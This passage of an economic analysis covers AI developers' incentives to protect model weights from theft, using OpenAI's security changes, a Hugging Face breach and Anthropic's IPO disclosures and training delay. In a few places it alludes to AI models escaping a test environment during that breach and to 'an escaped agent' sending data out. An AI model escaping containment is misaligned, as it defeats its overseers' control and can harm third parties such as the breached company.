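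Those sales may be months apart, and in the meantime the company releases new models and signs large contracts. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic would not help either, because Anthropic disclosed its own incidents nine days after OpenAI did.

The breach may also have attracted some customers. It showed how capable OpenAI's models were at difficult technical work, and a business that wants a powerful model might care more about that than about a failed test environment. If so, revenue growth reflects both the business OpenAI gained by showing what its models could do and the business it lost by failing to control them. The theft of a model would attract customers in this way much less, or not at all.

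Hugging Face, the victim, also did well. On September 3, seven weeks after the breach became public, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Investors had valued the company at $4.5 billion in 2023.

The sale shows that the breach did not ruin Hugging Face, but Nvidia might have paid more without it. Yahoo's 2017 sale to Verizon allowed a better estimate of how much a breach lowered the price. The companies had agreed on a price before Yahoo disclosed two huge breaches, and they then reduced it by $350 million, or about 7 percent. The same calculation for Hugging Face would require knowing what Nvidia was willing to pay before July.

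### What OpenAI changed

Five people told Reuters that OpenAI employees had raised security concerns with executives and the board since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some employees concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense.

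Part of the complaint was that anyone with access to OpenAI's main code repository could read technical details of projects they did not work on. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive work, including the model weights, elsewhere under strict controls, according to UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*.

These complaints continued after the 2023 theft, though OpenAI did take steps on security. In 2024 it set up a Safety and Security Committee and appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, to its board. Its head of security said that year that the company had begun investing in security years before ChatGPT.

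The changes in 2026 look larger. OpenAI moved engineers to security work in August. In November it said it would hire outside specialists to attack its defenses and pay up to $172,000 for reports of exceptional flaws, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați*. It is also giving four research groups, including METR and Apollo Research, access to some internal models, training data and code, though it can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons.

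OpenAI's known security changes were fairly modest after a secret theft of its own information and much larger after a public attack on another company, Hugging Face. That would make sense if managers respond mainly to harm that outsiders can see. But between 2023 and 2026, OpenAI's models also became far better at hacking, and the company came to have much more to lose. Either change could have led it to spend more on security even without the Hugging Face breach.

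Some of the new protection should also make weight theft harder. Isolating test systems from the internet limits what an escaped agent or an intruder can send out. It does much less to stop employees who steal from systems they are allowed to use.

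## What an AI developer would lose if its model weights were stolen

A developer could lose money from weight theft in two ways. If people learn of the theft, customers may leave, investors may sell their shares, and courts or regulators may impose costs. Even if nobody discovers the theft, whoever has the copy may take some of the developer's sales or catch up with its technology.

Call the reputational loss R and the competitive loss C. If d is the probability that a theft becomes public, the developer's expected loss from a theft is dR + C, which takes the place of L in the earlier decision rule. A security measure that lowers the yearly probability of theft by Δp is therefore worth

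Δp(dR + C)

to the developer each year.

For example, a company worth $1 trillion might consider a measure that lowers the chance of theft by 5 percentage points a year. This example assumes that half of all thefts become public and that the stolen copy does the company no competitive harm. If R is 1 percent of the company's value, or $10 billion, the measure is worth 0.05 × 0.5 × $10 billion, or $250 million a year. If R is 10 percent, it is worth $2.5 billion a year. The table adds two possible values of C.

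| Reputational loss | C = 0 | C = $20 billion | C = $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion (1%) | **$0.25 billion a year** | $1.25 billion | $5.25 billion |
| $100 billion (10%) | **$2.5 billion a year** | $3.5 billion | $7.5 billion |

A penalty of 1 percent is too small for an event study of one company to detect, but it can still justify a lot of spending on security. For example, $250 million a year would pay 500 security engineers $500,000 each.

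A share-price penalty can also justify far too little spending on security. If the theft would do $500 billion of harm to other people (an invented figure), the same measure is worth about $25 billion a year to society. A company facing a 1 percent penalty would pay at most a hundredth of that, and one facing a 10 percent penalty would pay only about a tenth.

### Thefts that nobody discovers

The probability d depends on whether the developer notices the theft and whether anyone then makes it public. Brundage points out that a company might suffer no direct financial or reputational loss from a hack the public never hears about. But secrecy prevents only R, and the developer bears the competitive loss either way. If d is 50 percent, a dollar of competitive loss therefore gives the developer twice as much reason to protect itself as a dollar of reputational loss.

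A developer that fears only for its reputation also has little reason to look for intruders. Suppose the yearly chance of theft is 10 percent, R is $10 billion and C is zero. Monitoring that raises d from 50 to 80 percent adds $300 million a year to the developer's expected loss, unless it also makes theft less likely. It would have to reduce the chance of theft to about 6 percent to leave the developer no worse off. If C were $20 billion, a reduction to about 9 percent would be enough, because each prevented theft would save the developer much more.

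A developer might also conclude that nobody has stolen its weights because no copycat models have appeared. The strength of that evidence depends on what a thief would do with the weights. If there was a 20 percent chance of a theft last year, and a thief who wanted to sell the model had a 90 percent chance of revealing the theft, a year without copycats lowers the probability of a theft to about 2 percent. But an intelligence agency that wanted the model for its own work might have only a 10 percent chance of revealing the theft, in which case the probability would fall only to 18 percent.

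Stolen copies can also be hard to recognize. A thief can train the model further until it answers differently, and a rival that trained its own model on the original's answers may have a similar one without stealing the weights.

### How long a stolen model stays valuable

Anthropic's revenue allows a rough estimate of C. The German investor article *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) reports unaudited revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026. If a thief took 5 percent of sales at that rate for six months, and each lost dollar of sales reduced Anthropic's profit by 50 cents, C would be about $850 million. That is 0.05 percent of the company's market value, which *Anthropic Aktie* (2026) puts at about $1.6 trillion in early December.

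If the theft instead permanently lowered Anthropic's profits by 5 percent, C would be about $80 billion, almost a hundred times as much. Investors pay mainly for future models, so C depends mostly on whether a theft affects those models or only sales of the stolen one.

Rivals would probably match a developer's model fairly soon even without stealing it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that leading US developers were "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of the main Chinese ones, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. He was explaining why a six-week delay was a real sacrifice, so he had some reason to stress how close the competition was. But Brundage also thought no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor.

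A thief who needs two months to get a copied model running has used up a third of a six-month lead. Meanwhile, the developer keeps releasing new models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 and two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, seven weeks later, according to the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. An older model keeps some value when a new one appears, but the developer can't charge as much for it.

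A model's training cost is a poor measure of C. A thief may save that money, but the developer has already spent it and still has its own copy of the model. RAND cites training cost estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and newer models cost more.

### What a thief needs to take customers

Customers seem to favor the company with the best model. The Wall Street Journal reported in December that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, barely more than two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its target. The Journal blamed a lukewarm reception for OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. The figure also casts doubt on the earlier report of nearly $70 billion in September. Anthropic's growth had slowed in the third quarter, which the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes partly to models that compared poorly with OpenAI's.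 A thief who could offer the same model to the same customers at a lower price might therefore take a lot of business.

Most thieves could not run a stolen model at commercial scale. RAND notes that someone with the weights also needs the model's architecture, or basic structure, and the computing power to run it. In 2024 RAND put the cost of running a leading model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the pieces of words that models process. At that price, a spy agency that used 10 million tokens a day would pay at most $50. A business that served customers a trillion tokens a day would pay up to $5 million a day, or $1.8 billion a year, and would need enough chips. Anthropic has committed $900.9 billion to infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), and a rival would not gain any of that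 capacity by copying the weights.

A shortage of chips therefore protects the developer's sales much better than it protects the public. A small group trying to break into computer systems or design a weapon could do a lot of harm with far less computing power than a commercial service needs.

The thief would also have to find customers. Large American and European companies would probably avoid a model they knew was stolen, because the developer could sue the seller and perhaps them too. If the developer sells nothing in the thief's country, it has no sales there to lose. A thief who published the weights could do more commercial damage, since anyone with enough chips could then run the model. Publication would also reveal the theft, so the developer would suffer both competitive and reputational losses.

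### Whether the weights help a rival's research

The competitive loss would be largest if the stolen model helped a rival build better models. Thezvi reads Anthropic's plan as using AI to develop more capable AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If that reading is right, Anthropic's models are research tools as well as products.

A rival nine months behind the developer would gain about 2.7 months if a stolen model made its research 30 percent faster for nine months. But the rival may be able to buy access to the model, train on its answers or use a published model instead. If these alternatives alone made its research 20 percent faster, the theft would add only 10 percentage points, or about 27 days.

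The developer would therefore lose most from the theft of a model it has not released, because rivals have no legal way to use it. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei later wrote that the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A rival that had stolen Mythos in February could have used it for research during those four months.

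Stolen weights might also reveal some of the developer's methods, and RAND thinks a thief might be able to infer the architecture. But the weights don't directly show how the developer chose its training data or organized the training, and a thief who doesn't know this cannot easily produce the next model. Brundage doubts that companies can afford to protect most of their methods anyway, because an engineer can remember one and explain it in a sentence or two. A rival that has already hired engineers who know the methods may learn little more from the weights.

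The loss, C, would probably be well under 1 percent of a large developer's value if a thief without many chips copied a model that was already on sale. It could be several percent if an established competitor with plenty of chips stole an unreleased model. These are guesses, and the second one depends heavily on how much current models speed up research.

### Customer data, trade secrets and weights

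Weights differ from both customer data and typical trade secrets in ways that affect the developer's loss.

| | Customer data | A typical trade secret | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed | Mainly customers | Mainly the owner | The owner, and the public if the thief misuses the model |
| Whom the owner must tell | Often the customers | Usually nobody, unless the loss matters to investors | Usually nobody, unless the loss matters to investors |
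| What the thief needs | Someone to defraud, or a buyer | Engineers and often a factory | Chips and the model's architecture |
| How long the theft pays | Years, for Social Security numbers | Up to decades in slow-moving industries | Probably months to a year or two |

The share-price reaction to breaches of customer data reflects expected lawsuits, the possible loss of customers and what investors learn about the company's management. Only the last clearly applies to weight theft, so the usual loss of 1 or 2 percent is a very rough guide to R. It could be too high, because weight theft would not directly harm the developer's customers, or too low, because customers send AI developers confidential documents and might doubt that a company that failed to protect its own most valuable asset would protect theirs.

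The fall in revenue after espionage is the closest evidence for C, but the 40 percent fall that Kao and Tadepalli found is probably much too high for weights. The firms in their study lost the most in industries that do little research, where a technology stays useful for a long time. Also, many industrial secrets are instructions for making a product, which a thief can keep using and improving, whereas weights are one finished version.

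American Superconductor's main customer stole its code and stopped buying from it. The case may apply to weight theft in one respect, since a very large customer with its own chips could steal an AI developer's weights and stop buying from it, though most customers lack the chips.

### What Anthropic told investors

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. An IPO requires the company to publish a prospectus describing its business and risks. OpenAI was still unlisted in early December, and *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026) calls Anthropic the first pure AI company on the stock market.

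Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that intruders could gain access to its models and other intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It named states, hackers working for them and insiders as possible thieves. It also said that spies might get jobs at the company under false identities and that outsiders might pressure employees to share sensitive data.

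Such warnings are weak evidence of how much Anthropic thinks it would lose, because companies list every serious risk they can think of, partly so that shareholders can't later sue them for hiding one. The warnings may even reduce R a little, by making such lawsuits harder to win and by leading investors to price in the risk of theft beforehand.

Anthropic also said it had delayed pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for a new base model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against weight theft. It warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. Amodei announced on November 30 that the delay would last at least six weeks, until January, so the company could improve both the security of the weights and the model's alignment with human values. He said no security incident had prompted the delay.

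Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so outsiders cannot check that the company moved it. The objection is fair, but the post also concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did delay something. Outsiders also cannot judge whether the extra weeks made the weights much safer.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, fixed more than 18,000 security issues and began replacing other companies' software with its own. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders.

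A rough calculation suggests the delay could be in Anthropic's own interest. The company's revenue grew by about $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If a six-week delay pushed back all of that growth, revenue would be about $2.5 billion a quarter lower until Anthropic caught up. The real cost is probably much smaller, because the company kept selling and releasing other models.

Suppose the delay cost $1 billion in profit and lowered the chance of theft by 5 percentage points for one year. It would pay for itself if dR + C were at least $20 billion, or 1.25 percent of the company's value. The delay could plausibly have paid for itself, especially as it also had other benefits. It therefore doesn't show on its own that Anthropic acted partly for the public's sake, though Anthropic may well have done so.

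### What changes when a developer goes public

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, so researchers cannot use its share price to measure how investors reacted to its incidents earlier that year. If thieves stole its weights now, researchers could look for an effect on its daily share price, which they could not do for OpenAI.

A stock-market listing probably raises d, because listed companies must follow the SEC's four-day reporting rule and shareholders can sue a company that misleads them. It doesn't by itself change how much business the developer would lose from a theft. The reporting rule doesn't help when the company fails to notice a theft. The US attorney general can also allow a delay when disclosure would endanger national security, which could well apply if a foreign state stole the weights.

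Researchers would still struggle to measure the penalty. Anthropic's shares ranged from $73.85 to $123.20 in little more than a week. If the standard deviation of their unexplained daily returns were 8 percent, a three-day abnormal loss would have to exceed about 27 percent, or more than $400 billion in market value, to be statistically significant. Researchers also would not have the 120 trading days of returns needed to estimate the usual market model until May 2027.

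The rise in Anthropic's share price after the announcement on November 30 is almost no evidence of what investors thought the six-week delay would cost. The price rose about 7 percent that morning, and Tech Trenches concluded that the market did not see the delay as a cost. By the close the shares were up 15.9 percent, which added about $190 billion to the company's value. But funds that track the MSCI stock indexes had to buy the shares that day, and there were rumors of strong November revenue. CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026) adds that several brokers had started to recommend the shares. Investors had also known since October about a delay of more than a month.

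The people who decide on security at Anthropic have less to fear from shareholders than most executives do. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board. Outside investors angry about a theft could sell their shares but could not replace Amodei.

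Founders who are hard to dismiss lack the fear of dismissal that led the chief executive in the earlier example to spend more on security than shareholders would like. Owning a large part of the company doesn't give them another reason to spend that much, because they bear the same share of the cost of security as of the loss from a theft.

The trust could make up for some of this. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in Anthropic and to understand AI safety and national security, so they might punish a theft that barely moved the share price. Thezvi, however, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

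Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and a stated public purpose. They can therefore give some weight to the external harm. In the example with a 1 percent penalty and no competitive loss, suppose the directors counted each dollar of the $500 billion external harm as 2 cents. They would act as if a theft cost the company another $10 billion, and would pay $750 million a year for the measure instead of $250 million. However, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, so how much weight the directors give the external harm depends mostly on their own preferences.

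### The case that developers already have strong incentives

RAND accepts that companies have always had a commercial reason to protect their models. The weights are a single set of files that hold the results of a developer's spending on data, chips and research. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, describes and rejects a broader version of this view, in which people who favor light regulation argue that AI companies already want to avoid both Chinese dominance and technical catastrophes.

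A good reputation may also attract staff and customers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rival companies became much more interested in the practice once candidates told them this. He says he sometimes sees the same effect among customers. If he is right, visibly good security benefits a developer even when nobody tries to steal the weights, and Δp(dR + C) understates its value. He has an obvious interest in this account, and it applies less well to protections that outsiders can't see.

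Developers could have too much incentive to prevent some thefts. Suppose a stolen copy forces a developer to cut its prices, which costs it $2 billion a year and saves its customers the same amount. The developer would pay to avoid that loss, although society as a whole would lose nothing at first. Society would lose later if developers invested less in new models because they expected thieves to copy them.

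### The harm that developers do not bear

The main weakness of the argument for strong incentives is that wanting to prevent a national disaster is different from bearing the losses it causes. RAND treats the public's security and interests as an additional reason to protect weights, separate from the commercial one. A company's managers may sincerely care about the public, but competitors who care less can move faster. Chakravorti (2026) makes a related complaint in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, arguing that the prospectus has little on the risks to people other than investors and that AI companies need a second prospectus to cover them.

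The commercial incentive is also weaker when there are several similar developers. If half of the thieves whom one developer keeps out go on to steal an equally good model from another, the first developer still faces the new competitor half of the time, so its own security prevents only half of C. With an R of $10 billion and a C of $20 billion, the measure in the first example would be worth $750 million a year to it instead of $1.25 billion.

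Reputational damage can also spread between companies. Anthropic warned investors that a serious safety incident involving any company's advanced AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If weight theft has the same effect, each developer bears only part of the reputational damage its weak security causes.

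Arnold argues that the government should treat the most dangerous models as strategic assets, with government-audited data centers, security clearances for staff and state secrecy for the models. He argues this partly because he doubts that commercial companies can defend themselves against a determined state at all. If he is right, a larger penalty would achieve little. He therefore wants the government to share the cost.

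Brundage is more hopeful about protecting weights, but he also thinks companies underinvest in research that would make security cheaper for everyone. A developer that invented a practical way to keep weights encrypted while a model runs would pay the whole cost, but its competitors would get much of the benefit. He suggests that governments and philanthropists help pay for such work.

A rule that applied to every developer could make them more willing to adopt security measures without raising anyone's penalty for a breach. Brundage sees lost speed as the main drawback of security, and much of the harm comes from falling behind competitors that don't slow down. A measure that costs one developer $1 billion when it acts alone might cost it only $200 million if its rivals had to do the same. A developer that valued the measure at $250 million a year would then adopt it only if its rivals had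 to. The saving would be smaller if rivals in other countries did not have to follow the rule.
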